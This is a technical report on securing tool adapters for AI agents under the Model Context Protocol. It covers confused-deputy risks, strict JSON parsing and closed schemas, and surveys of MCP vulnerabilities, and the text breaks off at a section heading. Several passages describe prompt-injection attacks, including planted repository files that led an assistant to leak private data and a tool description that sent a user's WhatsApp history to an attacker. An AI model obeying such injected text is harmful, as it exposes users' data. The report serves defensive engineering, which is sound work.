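# Building and testing secure tool adapters for AI agents

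## What a tool adapter is and why it must be trusted

An AI agent consists of a language model and the software that carries out the model's requests. The model produces only text, so when a coding agent reads a source file, commits a change or downloads a web page, a separate piece of code called a tool adapter performs the operation. The adapter receives a structured request, called a tool call, from the model. It checks the call, which contains a tool name and a set of arguments, and carries it out with its own authority, such as the permissions of an operating-system account or a token for a repository host. The host is the application that runs the model, configures the adapters and acts for the user.

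At first, developers wrote this code anew for every application (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *MCPGuard*). Many adapters now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024 as an open protocol for agents to discover and call tools. In MCP, an adapter is called a server, and the part of the host that communicates with it is called a client. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that appeared in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

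The rest of this report uses one example. A developer uses a coding agent on a project in the directory `/srv/ws/app`, the agent's workspace, and wants the agent to stay inside it. The host offers four tools. `read_file` returns the contents of a file, `stage_files` adds changed files to the next git commit, `fetch_url` retrieves a web page, and `open_pull_request` proposes the finished change on a repository host. All four adapters run under the developer's account.

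### The path of one tool call

Before the model can call anything, the host asks each adapter for its list of tools. The adapter returns a name, a plain-language description and a schema of the arguments for each tool, and the host puts these into the text that the model reads. The developer then types a request: a date test has been failing since yesterday, find the cause and propose a fix. The model's reply contains a call to `read_file`, which the host extracts and forwards. Under the July 2026 revision of the protocol, set out in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the core of the message looks like this:

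```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "read_file",
            "arguments": {"path": "tests/test_dates.py"}}}
```

The full message also carries an identifier and some metadata about the client. At this point the host may show the call to the developer and wait for approval. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call, so a host that runs every call automatically still conforms.

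The adapter now parses the message, checks whether the path is acceptable, joins it to the workspace root and calls the operating system to open `/srv/ws/app/tests/test_dates.py`. The operating system checks whether the developer's account may read that file, but it has no information that a model chose the path or that the developer wanted to keep the agent in one directory. If the file opens, the adapter wraps its contents in a result, the host adds the result to the model's context, and the model continues, perhaps with another call.

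| Value | In the example | Who sets it | Who else can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool description and schema | "Returns the contents of a file" | The adapter's author | Anyone who can alter the adapter |
| Tool name | `read_file` | The model | Anyone whose text the model has read |
| Path argument | `tests/test_dates.py` | The model | Anyone whose text the model has read |
| Workspace root | `/srv/ws/app` | The host | Nobody, provided that the adapter takes it from the host's configuration alone |
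| Account that opens the file | The developer's | The host, when it starts the adapter | Nobody, for the length of the call |
| File contents in the result | Source code of the test | Whoever last wrote the file | Outside contributors whose changes the project accepted |

The model composes each tool call partly from the results of earlier ones, so the contents of a file it reads can affect the arguments it passes later. A stranger who contributed a test file therefore has some influence over the address that `fetch_url` receives.

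### Why the arguments are untrusted when the user is honest

The developer in the example is honest and has asked for something reasonable, but that is little reason to trust the arguments, because the developer did not write them.

Prompt injection is text that leads a model to follow an attacker's instructions. The indirect form matters most for adapters. The attacker leaves instructions in a web page, an email or a code repository that an agent is likely to read during ordinary work. Wang and colleagues trace the weakness to how MCP hosts put user requests, tool descriptions and tool results into the model's context, where the model may fail to separate data from instructions. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a case from early 2025 in which attackers contributed malicious files to public GitHub repositories. A developer's assistant read one of these files through a repository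 tool. The file's text then led the assistant, which had legitimate access to everything it used, to leak data from private repositories through a second tool.

Models also get arguments wrong when no attacker is involved. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, an adapter that receives an invalid value, such as a departure date in the past, should return an error inside the normal result, worded so that the model can correct the value and try again. Retrying makes agents much more useful, but it probably also weakens security. After an adapter refuses a path, the model may send several variants of it within seconds, and one of them may by chance get through a gap in the check that an attacker would have had to search for.

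Guessed names are a worse kind of error because they can be well formed. A model that has not seen the name of the project's repository may supply a plausible one, and on a public repository host that name may belong to somebody else. `open_pull_request` would then publish the developer's changes in a stranger's project. A model may also guess identifiers that the adapter itself issues, such as one that refers to an open browser session in later calls. The specification advises making these identifiers opaque, because visible internal structure encourages guessing.

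An adapter usually can't distinguish these causes, so it has to treat the string it receives as if an attacker had written it. Many adapters don't. According to Wang and colleagues, some MCP servers skip rigorous validation for flexibility or speed, and paste model-generated values straight into shell commands or database queries.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave this situation its name, using a "nearly true" story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler collected statistics on which language features people used. To let it save them, the operators gave it permission to write to any file in its system directory, SYSX. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file in SYSX. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write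 in that directory, and the debugging output replaced the company's billing records.

Hardy explains why the obvious fixes all fail. The compiler cannot refuse names in other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It cannot refuse names in SYSX, partly because its code predates that directory and partly because some users may have legitimate access to it. Blocking the billing file by name leaves every other sensitive file exposed. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the operators gave the compiler its extra permission. The problem, according to Hardy, was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and its own licence over SYSX, and no way to specify which it was using for a given file. A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority leads it to use that authority.

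`read_file` is in the same position as the compiler. It runs with the full permissions of the developer's account, so it can open the developer's SSH keys, other customers' projects and saved browser sessions, but the agent it acts for should have access to only one directory. The model chooses which file to request, and the operating system checks only the adapter's permissions. If a planted comment leads the model to request a private key, the key ends up in the model's context even though every component works as designed. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection in general as a confused-deputy problem, in which untrusted content returned by a tool acts with the authority of the human who started the task.

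Hardy's own remedy was a capability system, in which a program refers to a file through an unforgeable token that both identifies the file and grants access to it. The compiler would hold one token for the statistics file, the user would give it another for the debugging output, and a file name alone would not open anything. This only partly carries over to agents, because a model can produce only text, which serves as a name rather than an unforgeable token. The Model Context Protocol specification draws this distinction for the identifiers that an adapter issues. Where callers log in, an identifier is "a name, not a capability", and the adapter should check on every call that the caller may use it. Where callers do not log in, anyone who has the string has access, so it must be hard to guess and should expire. Even then, the string is in the model's context, where an injected instruction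 could get at it.

The adapter can hold the capability on the model's behalf, though. An adapter that keeps an open reference to `/srv/ws/app` and can reach files only through that reference restricts what the model's string can access much more tightly than one that accepts any path and then checks its text.

### Checking every access

Where the authority is broad, the adapter has to narrow it. The classic guide to doing this is *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that gives eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One of them, complete mediation, is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder conclude that the system needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be suspicious of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier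 check, since the authority may have changed in between.

Both apply to adapters almost word for word. A host with an "always allow" button for `read_file` remembers the result of an authority check, and the next call may request a path the developer would have refused. Until recently, MCP also encouraged adapters to rely on an established connection, because the server issued a session identifier that every later request had to carry. In the July 2026 revision, each call is a self-contained request that any instance of the server can handle (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An adapter that follows the revision cannot rely on what it decided earlier in the connection, which is probably better for security.

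The principle applies to every access, and one tool call can cause several. `fetch_url` may receive a redirect to a different address. `stage_files` may run git, which reads configuration files not named in the call. Checking the arguments only when the call arrives covers just the first access, so the check belongs as close as possible to each operation.

Three more of the 1975 principles bear directly on the design:

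- Fail-safe defaults: access should depend on explicit permission, with refusal as the default. A mistake in a list of permitted things tends to block something legitimate, and a user complains. A mistake in a list of forbidden things lets something through, and nobody notices.
- Least privilege: a program should run with the smallest set of permissions that its job needs. An adapter under the developer's full account violates this from the start, and its own checks are then the only barrier between the model and everything the developer can reach.
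- Economy of mechanism: protection code should be small enough to inspect line by line, because ordinary use does not exercise the improper paths and so will not reveal them.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as warnings that a design departing from them may be flawed, and did not claim that following them makes a system flawless.

Surapani and colleagues, whose review draws on 89 primary sources, apply complete mediation to agents by authorizing each tool call separately instead of giving the agent a broad credential at the start. They propose basing each decision on both who delegated which authority to whom and where the content that prompted the action came from. An adapter normally has some information about delegation but almost none about the content's origin. For example, it can establish that `docs/plan.md` lies in the workspace, but not whether the model asked for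 the file because of the developer's request or a sentence on a web page, so a valid call may still be harmful.

### What the checks assume about the adapter

All of these checks are code in the adapter. They constrain the model because it can reach the file or the network only through the adapter, but the adapter itself could skip them, or perform them and then copy the developer's keys elsewhere. Everything said here about a correct `read_file` therefore assumes that the adapter's author is honest and that the host runs the code the author published.

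Argument checks address the confused deputy problem, in which a legitimate program receives a malicious request. They don't address Trojan horses, a related problem Hardy mentions briefly, in which the program itself is malicious and the request is legitimate.

The assumption fails often enough to matter. Shen and colleagues point out that MCP doesn't require servers to have a cryptographic identity, and that a host typically trusts an adapter because of its web address or its location on disk. They cite a flaw in `mcp-remote`, a package that connects hosts to remote servers (CVE-2025-6514), that let a malicious server run commands on the machine of anyone who connected to it. Wang and colleagues describe adapters that work as advertised until people depend on them and then change silently through an update. An adapter's description can also carry an attack, since it enters the model's context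 before any call. Wang and colleagues report a demonstration in which a tool that appeared to return a fact of the day caused the user's WhatsApp history to be sent to an attacker's phone number.

Restraining an adapter requires a control outside it, such as a sandbox, in which the operating system limits what the adapter's process can read, write or contact. Reviewing the adapter's code and pinning its version also help. Even good argument checks do not restrain the adapter.

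### What goes wrong in honest adapters

The published record of MCP flaws is recent. In *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, He, Patel and Wang (2026) searched the CVE database, the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities, for entries from January 2025 to February 2026 that mentioned MCP. Of the 119 records they found, they excluded 72 in which MCP stood for something else, such as a term in chip packaging or Linux drivers. They also excluded 11 that were duplicates or marked as reserved or rejected, 8 that mentioned the protocol only in passing, and 4 that were incomplete or unconfirmed, which left 24 vulnerabilities.

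He and colleagues attribute 18 of the 24 to insufficient input validation, meaning the software passed an outside value to a command, file path, code generator or parser without adequate checks. Seven are command injections, in which a value executes as part of a command, and five are path traversals, in which a path leads outside the intended directory. Four are other forms of remote code execution.

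Only 11 of the 24 flaws are in MCP servers, the adapters; eight are in clients and five in shared development libraries. By the paper's labels, eight of the 11 server flaws come from input validation, so the overall pattern holds for adapters too. The mix of flaws differs, though, as servers have all five path traversals but only two of the seven command injections. Three of the server flaws are in Anthropic's own git server.

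The sample is too small to support much beyond this. It contains 24 disclosures, compared with a six-figure number of public tools. The disclosures reflect where researchers looked and what maintainers chose to publish, and they don't provide a rate of flaws per adapter. Twenty of the records have no disclosure date more precise than a year, so the data can't show trends over time. Two reviewers re-examined 30 excluded records as a quality check, and the paper oddly reports both that they approved every exclusion and that their agreement was 96.7%.

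The severity labels need more caution. He and colleagues rate 14 flaws Critical and seven High, together 87.5% of the dataset. They rate all three git-server flaws Critical, but their own bibliography lists lower scores for two of them. On the standard ten-point scale, High begins at 7.0 and Critical at 9.0. One flaw scores 8.1 under version 3 of the scoring system and 6.4 under version 4, and the other scores 7.1 and 6.3, so both are High under version 3 and Medium under version 4. Correcting just those two records by version 4 would lower the share of Critical and High flaws to 79%.

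### The June 2026 audit of an agent runtime

A much larger set of flaws comes from a single project, OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers and that can use the shell, files, browser and stored credentials. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (June 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues collected all 602 security advisories that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, and kept the 446 for which they could recover the vulnerable JavaScript or TypeScript code.

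Authorization bypass is by far the largest class, with 77 advisories. Path traversal (31) and command injection (30) are prominent again, followed by server-side request forgery (20), where a program sends a network request to a destination its caller should not be able to reach. Authorization bypass mainly involves acceptable input from a party who had no right to the operation, rather than malformed input. This suggests that the large share of input validation flaws in the 24-record dataset may partly reflect which flaws reach the CVE catalogue. Severity also differs, with 12 of the 446 advisories rated Critical and 134 rated High, about a third in total.

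Zhang and colleagues also explain why ordinary bugs do so much damage in this kind of software. Every stage of the runtime, from parsing the model's output to asking for permission, runs with the full privileges of the user who started it. No internal boundary contains a fault, so one missing check can give untrusted text direct access to the user's files.

They then measured how well automated code scanners find such flaws. On 217 advisories they had set aside while writing their own rules, the commercial scanner Semgrep Pro flagged 21.7%, and the extended security rules of CodeQL, a code-analysis tool, flagged 13.8%. Semgrep Pro found none of the 15 flaws that involve following symbolic links. With rules written for agent runtimes, the two tools reached 66.8% and 75.1%. These figures are generous because a flaw counted as found if the scanner reported anything in a file that the later fix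 changed. When the team ran the extended scanners on the current OpenClaw code, each produced more than 3,400 findings, and in a hand-checked sample of 25 from each tool, only three were real instances of the pattern the rule described.

The study covers only disclosed flaws in one project, so its proportions may not apply to a small adapter with four tools, but its explanation of what the scanners miss probably does. The custom rules did well on flaws with a recognisable pattern in the code, such as a path joined to user input with no containment check nearby. They did poorly on incomplete lists of forbidden items, where even the better tool found only half the flaws, because recognising that an entry is missing requires knowing what the author meant to forbid, and the code doesn't show that.

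## Parsing the request and rejecting unknown fields

An adapter can list the fields a tool call may contain, which avoids relying on an incomplete list of forbidden ones. This is practical because a tool needs only a few fields and its author knows all of them. A closed schema describes a tool's arguments and makes any undeclared field an error. It applies Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default to the structure of the request, before the adapter interprets any values.

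In the running example, `stage_files` takes a list of paths and a size limit in kilobytes. It refuses to stage any file above the limit, which keeps large build outputs out of a commit. MCP messages are in JSON, a text format for structured data, and MCP adapters describe their arguments in a companion language called JSON Schema:

```json
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "paths": {"type": "array", "minItems": 1, "maxItems": 100,
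             "items": {"type": "string", "minLength": 1, "maxLength": 1024}},
   "max_file_kb": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 1024}},
 "required": ["paths", "max_file_kb"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
```

The last line closes the schema. Without it, a request that also contained `"force": true` would be valid.

### From bytes to a typed object

The order of the steps matters, because some of the evidence disappears along the way.

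1. Limit the size. The adapter counts bytes as they arrive and stops at a fixed maximum, before it parses anything, since a parser can use far more memory than the text itself. A limit on nesting depth belongs here too.
2. Parse once. One parser reads the text and refuses anything that is not complete, valid JSON. It does not repair a message that breaks off halfway.
3. Reject repeated keys. The JSON standard, RFC 8259, only recommends that the names in an object be unique. Many parsers keep the last copy of a repeated field and some keep the first. The check has to happen during parsing, because afterwards only one copy is left and a schema validator has nothing to find.
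4. Match field names exactly, with no change of case, trimming of spaces or substitution of similar characters.
5. Validate against the closed schema. This step catches undeclared fields, missing fields, wrong types and values out of range.
6. Build a typed object, meaning a structure in the adapter's own programming language with one member for each declared field. Host-set values, such as the workspace root, come from the host's configuration and never from the arguments.
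7. Discard the original text and pass on only the object. The containment check, the git command and the log then all use the same values.

In Python the procedure is short. `StageFiles` is a read-only record with two members, `validate` is a JSON Schema validator, and `reject_constant` is a function that always raises an error:

```python
def unique_fields(pairs):
    result = {}
    for name, value in pairs:
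        if name in result:
            raise Rejected(f'Field "{name}" appears more than once.')
        result[name] = value
    return result

def parse_stage_files(raw: bytes) -> StageFiles:
    if len(raw) > 65_536:
        raise Rejected("The arguments exceed 64 KiB.")
    args = json.loads(raw.decode("utf-8"),
                      object_pairs_hook=unique_fields,
                      parse_constant=reject_constant)
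    validate(args, STAGE_FILES_SCHEMA)
    return StageFiles(paths=tuple(args["paths"]),
                      max_file_kb=int(args["max_file_kb"]))
```

The code uses `reject_constant` because Python's parser accepts `NaN` ("not a number") by default, although JSON has no such value. Every ordering comparison with `NaN` is false, so a check that rejects sizes larger than the limit would let it through. The code calls `int` because JSON Schema counts `200.0` as an integer, while Python parses it as a floating-point number.

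Most adapter authors never see the raw text because they use a software development kit (SDK) that parses the whole message before calling the tool's code. The first four steps therefore depend on the SDK. An author can test the SDK by sending it an oversized message, one with a repeated key and one with a misspelled field name. If it accepts repeated keys, the author can add a thin layer in front that parses strictly and passes the SDK newly written JSON.

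The host and the adapter are also separate programs, so they can't share a single parse. If the host shows the developer a parsed call for approval and then forwards the original text, the adapter may parse that text differently. The host should instead generate new JSON from the object it displayed and forward that.

In the July 2026 revision of MCP, HTTP requests repeat the method and tool name in their headers so that load balancers can route them without reading the body. Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates* explains that a server rejects a request if these values don't match the body. An adapter that skips this check could run a different tool from the one a gateway approved.

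### Why JSON Schema leaves objects open

Each JSON Schema keyword adds a constraint, so an empty schema accepts everything. The `properties` keyword constrains a field's value if the field is present, but it does not limit which fields may be present. A plain `{"type": "object"}` therefore accepts an object with any properties, as noted in a Model Context Protocol design document.

Setting `additionalProperties` to `false` rejects every field that the same schema object does not declare through `properties` or a name pattern. Nested objects each need their own setting. The keyword also rejects fields that are declared only in other schemas combined through `allOf`. For example, if a developer declares `paths` in a shared schema and `max_file_kb` in a second one, sets the keyword to `false` in both and combines them, each schema rejects the other's field, so any request containing either field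 fails. Deleting the keyword removes the conflict but lets unknown fields through again.

The keyword `unevaluatedProperties`, added to JSON Schema in 2019, is meant for schemas that combine several subschemas. Setting it to `false` at the outermost level allows the fields declared by any subschema that matched and rejects the rest. It has become more relevant to adapters since the Model Context Protocol (MCP) accepted a proposal to allow `allOf`, `anyOf` and `oneOf` in input schemas. Many older validators silently ignore keywords they don't recognise, so a schema that looks closed may still accept unknown fields. MCP defaults to the 2020-12 edition of JSON Schema, which includes the keyword, but the adapter's author should confirm that the installed validator supports it.

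The current Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs, but it recommends a closed schema only for tools that take no parameters. Its examples with parameters, such as a weather lookup and a database query, leave the schema open. An adapter can therefore conform fully and still accept fields its author never thought about. In *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026) found that all 5,778 tool schemas they surveyed accepted undeclared fields. Parsing each call once and keeping only the approved fields stopped all 7,412 of their crafted inputs.

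### Rejecting, dropping or forwarding an unknown field

An adapter that receives an unknown field can reject the call, drop the field, or pass it along. In Zod, a TypeScript validation library, `z.strictObject` rejects unknown fields, `z.object` drops them, and `z.looseObject` keeps them. Pydantic, a Python counterpart, offers the same choices and drops unknown fields by default. Many adapters therefore drop them without anyone having decided to. The examples in Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide to the official TypeScript SDK, use `z.object`.

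Two `git add` options that `stage_files` does not declare show why the handling of unknown fields matters. `force` stages files that git is configured to ignore, and `dry_run` previews the operation without performing it.

| Treatment | The call adds `"force": true` | The call adds `"dry_run": true` |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Git stages an ignored file, perhaps one that holds passwords | Git shows a preview, through an option that the adapter's author never reviewed |
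| Drop | Git refuses the ignored file, and the model gets no explanation of why `force` failed | Git stages the files although the model asked only for a preview |
| Reject | Nothing runs, and the error names the field | Nothing runs, and the error names the field |

Forwarding unknown fields does the most harm because it can replace values set by the host as well as add options. If an adapter keeps its configuration in a dictionary and merges the arguments over it, an undeclared field called `workspace_root` overwrites the host's value, `/srv/ws/app`. The containment check then runs correctly, but against a directory the model chose. Web developers call this flaw mass assignment.

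Dropping unknown fields prevents both problems if every layer does it, and against an attacker it may be nearly as good as rejecting them. It fails when the dropped field was meant to restrict the operation. If the field requested a preview, for example, the operation runs for real, and the model receives a success message and plans its next step as if it had only seen a preview. Dropping also discards a useful signal, since an unexpected `force` field may be the first visible sign of an injected instruction. Rejecting requires one more exchange with the model, which is usually a minor drawback.

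### Defaults, converted types and JSON inside strings

Closing the schema controls which fields get in, but the values that run can still differ from the values that someone checked.

In JSON Schema, `default` is only an annotation, so some libraries insert the default value when a field is absent and others leave it out. If the schema gave `max_file_kb` a default of 200 and the adapter's code treated a missing limit as no limit, a host that filled in defaults would show the developer a cap of 200 while git staged files of any size. The adapter should apply defaults only when it builds the typed object, and any log should record the completed object. Making the field required, as in the schema above, avoids the problem.

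Automatic type conversion causes similar trouble. Libraries that turn the text `"200"` into the number 200 differ in how they handle `""`, `" 200"` and `"2e2"`. Booleans are worse, because both Python and JavaScript treat any non-empty string as true, so code that tests `if force` will treat the text `"false"` as true. Very large integers lose their last digits in parsers that store every number in floating-point form, which could change a numeric identifier into someone else's. The Model Context Protocol limits integers that it copies into headers to the range that this form can represent exactly, just under 2^53 in either direction. Adapters would be safer if they applied the same limit to all integers and carried longer identifiers as strings.

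Some tools accept JSON text inside a string argument, such as a `metadata` string that `open_pull_request` parses later. The validator treats that value as an ordinary string, so repeated keys, undeclared fields and wrong types inside it all pass. Declaring a nested, closed object in the schema is a better design. If an outside service requires a string, the adapter can accept the object and convert it to a string itself. If the adapter must receive JSON text, that text needs the same seven steps as the outer message.

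Field values still need a canonical form, since one file can have several valid paths.

### Field names in the Go SDK

The official MCP SDK for Go had a flaw in the fourth step, according to the advisory reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-27896*. The SDK read protocol messages with Go's standard JSON package, which ignores letter case when it matches names to the fields of a Go structure. The SDK therefore accepted `Method` or `METHOD` in place of `method`. The package also treated two Unicode characters, an old form of the letter s and the kelvin symbol, as plain `s` and `k`. JSON-RPC, the message format beneath MCP, defines its field names exactly, so the SDK accepted messages it should have refused.

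Accepting field names that differ only in case can create a security risk when another program inspects the traffic. For example, a company might place a proxy in front of its adapters to block certain tools. If the proxy looks for `method` and a message contains `Method`, the proxy may let the message through, and the SDK will run the call. The advisory describes this as a possibility. The TypeScript and Python SDKs match case exactly and would have rejected the same message, so the risk depended on which programs an operator combined.

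OSV's *GHSA-wvj2-96wp-fq3f* (2026), published on 26 February 2026, gives a severity score of 7.0, the bottom of the High range. The score's components list no impact on the SDK itself and high impact on the confidentiality and integrity of other systems. They also indicate that an attack needs particular conditions, presumably a filter that reads names differently.

According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-27896 Detail*, the flaw affected versions before 1.3.1. The maintainers fixed it by switching to a different JSON parser, but that parser also matched names too loosely. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Go-Sdk package* reports that the new parser treated a name followed by a null character as equal to the name without one. A second correction followed in version 1.4.1, according to Docker Scout. Because even a fix aimed at loose name matching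 left some of it in place, an adapter's tests should check name matching directly instead of relying on a library's reputation.

In Go's standard `encoding/json` package, the `DisallowUnknownFields` setting rejects unknown fields but still accepts `Method` in place of `method`, because the package ignores case when matching field names. The newer `encoding/json/v2` package matches case exactly and rejects repeated names by default.

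### What the providers' strict modes guarantee

Several model providers offer a strict mode, which ties the model's output to the tool's schema. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes the method, grammar-constrained sampling, which allows the model to generate only tokens that can still lead to a valid result. Without it, Anthropic warns, the model might return `"2"` for `2` or leave out required fields. OpenAI gives a similar assurance if the schema stays within a supported subset of JSON Schema, and its example tool sets `strict` to true and `additionalProperties` to false. OpenAI also requires every field to appear in the `required` list, so a field that would otherwise be omitted takes the value `null`, which removes most of the ambiguity about defaults.

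An adapter that protects something still needs to validate tool calls, even though Anthropic lists "No need to validate and retry tool calls" among the benefits of strict mode. Skipping validation may be reasonable for a developer who wants fewer crashes. But an MCP tool definition has no field for strict mode, so the host decides whether to turn it on. The adapter can't detect whether strict mode is on, whether a model wrote the call, or whether another program changed it on the way. Strict mode also doesn't stop calls that are well formed but harmful.

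The guarantee also varies by provider and setting. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* describes a guarantee for the model's structured responses, not tool calls. A third-party Rust library, documented in Docs.rs' *adk-gemini 0.9.0*, deletes `additionalProperties` from tool schemas before sending them to Gemini's standard interface, to avoid errors, so a schema written to forbid unknown fields can allow them by the time it reaches the model. AWS's *Anthropic Claude tool use* warns that a faster delivery option for Claude, which skips JSON validation, may deliver invalid or partial JSON.

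AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* recommends strict mode together with closed schemas. It says that they remove much of the work from the application, but it still asks for validation before the tool runs. One mistake it lists is checking only what users type, on the assumption that a model can't produce malformed output. It is best to treat strict mode as a way to reduce the number of rejected calls, and to rely on the adapter's check against its own copy of the schema.

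### One request in six versions

The model has fixed the date bug and now has to stage the changed file. The table lists the arguments of six calls to `stage_files`, with the correct verdict and error message for each.

| Version | Arguments | Verdict | Error message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | `{"paths": ["src/dates.py"], "max_file_kb": 200}` | Accept | None |
| Extra field | `{"paths": ["src/dates.py"], "max_file_kb": 200, "force": true}` | Reject | Unknown field "force". Allowed fields: paths, max_file_kb. |
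| Repeated key | `{"paths": ["src/dates.py"], "paths": ["docs/plan.md"], "max_file_kb": 200}` | Reject | Field "paths" appears more than once. Send one list with every path. |
| Wrong case | `{"Paths": ["src/dates.py"], "max_file_kb": 200}` | Reject | Unknown field "Paths". Names are case-sensitive: use "paths". |
| Number as text | `{"paths": ["src/dates.py"], "max_file_kb": "200"}` | Reject | "max_file_kb" must be an integer from 1 to 1024, without quotation marks. |
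| Missing field | `{"max_file_kb": 200}` | Reject | Required field "paths" is missing. List at least one path. |

Accepting the first version means only that the request has the right shape. The adapter hasn't yet established that `src/dates.py` lies in the workspace.

The repeated key is the only case where the adapter can't determine the intended request. A parser that keeps the last copy would stage the plan, and one that keeps the first would stage the fix. The intended request is obvious in the cases of the wrong case and the number as text, so developers are tempted to repair them silently. The adapter should reject the request with the missing field because some code treats an absent list as "everything", and `stage_files` would then add every changed file in the workspace to the commit.

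These errors have to reach the model. MCP has two channels for failures, and for some time its text was ambiguous about which one to use for bad arguments. A protocol error goes to the host's software, and the model may never see it. A tool execution error is an ordinary result marked as a failure, which the host should pass to the model:

```json
{"resultType": "complete",
 "content": [{"type": "text",
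   "text": "Unknown field \"force\". Allowed fields: paths, max_file_kb. No files staged."}],
 "isError": true}
```

The Model Context Protocol (2025) clarified in its November 2025 revision that input validation errors belong in the tool's result, while malformed messages and unknown tool names remain protocol errors. The protocol's proposal for this change describes Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, sending the same booking request three times with a past date because the model never received the reason for the refusal. The specification has no explicit rule for repeated keys. A sensible reading is to return a tool execution error when the repeated key is inside `arguments` and a protocol error when it is elsewhere, since a message with two `method` fields doesn't make clear which method to call.

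The adapter should write these error messages itself. The official TypeScript SDK turns any exception in a tool's code into a result for the model and uses the exception's message as the text. A message from a library's exception might contain an absolute path or part of a configuration file. Field names and permitted ranges are safe to include because the model has already received them in the schema.

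### The case for leniency

Much of the internet follows the opposite rule, known as the robustness principle. In his 1980 specification of TCP, Jon Postel told implementers to "be conservative in what you do, be liberal in what you accept from others." A program that follows this principle can communicate with faulty or newer programs, and by ignoring unknown fields, it keeps working when others add new ones.

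Rejecting unknown fields can break clients. vLLM, an open-source program that serves language models, imitates OpenAI's interface, but OpenAI added the `strict` field to tool definitions after vLLM's developers had written their version. In *The OpenAI endpoint doesn't support function strict setting*, a post on vLLM's forum, Kevin reported that the server refused his requests, and the reply confirmed that it rejected the field whether its value was true or false. Ignoring the field would have been harmless when it was false, but when it was true, the client would have relied on a guarantee that the server did not provide, so this example only partly supports ignoring unknown fields.

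The main published reply is RFC 9413, *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, which Martin Thomson and David Schinazi wrote in 2023 for the Internet Architecture Board. They argue that tolerance hides faults from the people who could fix them. Faulty programs then spread, other programs have to accept the same errors, and the accidental behaviour becomes an undocumented part of the protocol. They recommend active maintenance, in which errors are visible and the specification changes when it needs to. The argument seems especially strong for adapters, because two programs that are tolerant in different ways can disagree about what a message means, as the Go SDK case showed.

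Forward compatibility is also an easier problem for tools than for TCP, because the adapter that checks a call is the same program that supplied the schema, usually minutes earlier. An author who wants a new field adds it to the schema, and the model receives it the next time the host fetches the tool list. Hosts may cache that list, for five minutes in the specification's example, so removing or renaming a field can briefly break calls. To avoid this, the author can publish the changed tool under a new name and keep the old one for a while. The protocol has similar arrangements for its own changes. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), every request now carries its protocol version, and the July 2026 release introduced a formal deprecation policy.

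An adapter should ignore entries it doesn't recognise in `_meta`, the separate object where MCP puts metadata about the client, because different programs may add their own entries there. It should still reject unknown fields in `arguments`, where every field can change the operation.

Another argument for leniency is that models make small mistakes, each rejection adds delay and expense, and a weak model may never find the right form. Returning a clear error addresses most of this, though there is little evidence of how much it helps. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator in which a model rehearses its tool calls before making them for real. The simulator's rules reject unsupported, missing and mistyped arguments and return the reason, and in the paper's tests they caught every such error. Removing argument validation lowered accuracy by only 1.5%, and that figure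 includes the effect of a second check by another model, which caught between 63% and 71% of values that had the right type but the wrong meaning. Still, the result gives no sign that strict checking makes agents less capable.

Retries also carry less risk here than for paths, because correcting a field name gives the model no information beyond the schema it already has. The adapter should still cap attempts, and AWS advises raising an alarm when validation failures become unusually frequent, since the cause may be an attack or a misconfigured client.

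If a model keeps sending `"200"` for `200`, the author can reasonably accept it. The schema should then declare that `max_file_kb` may be an integer or a string of one to four digits. The adapter should convert the string once, while building the typed object, and apply the range check to the result. The exception is then available to every program that reads the schema, whereas a library's default conversion wouldn't appear there.

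## Establishing which resource a request names

Once a call matches its schema, the adapter has to work out which file, repository, branch or account it refers to. If `open_pull_request` accepts a repository name as text, the name may be misspelled, now belong to somebody else, or have been planted by an attacker. Leaving the field out of the schema is often the best protection, because the model then can't send a value that the adapter would have to check.

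### Who should choose each value

The adapter's author has three options for each value an operation needs. The host can set it in the configuration. The adapter can issue a handle, a short identifier that the model sends back later for the adapter to look up in its own table. Or the model can write the value freely.

| Kind of value | Right for | In the running example | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
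| Host-set value | Anything that defines the limits of the agent's authority and stays the same for the whole task | The workspace root, the developer's account, the repository that receives the pull request | To work elsewhere, the developer has to change the configuration or start a second adapter |
| Handle | A choice among items that the adapter can list | One of three repositories that the developer has connected | The model needs an extra call to fetch the list, and the adapter has to maintain the table |
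| Free value | Content, and names that nobody can list in advance | The pull request's title, the path of a new file, the address for `fetch_url` | The adapter has to check every value it receives |

Many tools let the model supply any path or repository, even when the configuration could supply it, probably because one installation can then serve every project. In `open_pull_request`, the host should set the repository, since the developer is working on one project. The model could choose the target branch from a short list of handles, but the title and description have to be free text.

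Many adapter authors now face this choice again because MCP is phasing out Roots, a feature through which the host tells an adapter which directories to work in. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July 2026 revision deprecates Roots, with at least twelve months before removal, and suggests replacing it with tool parameters, resource addresses or server configuration. These options differ in security because server configuration leaves the choice of root to the host, while a tool parameter normally lets the model choose it.

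### The git server that ignored its own setting

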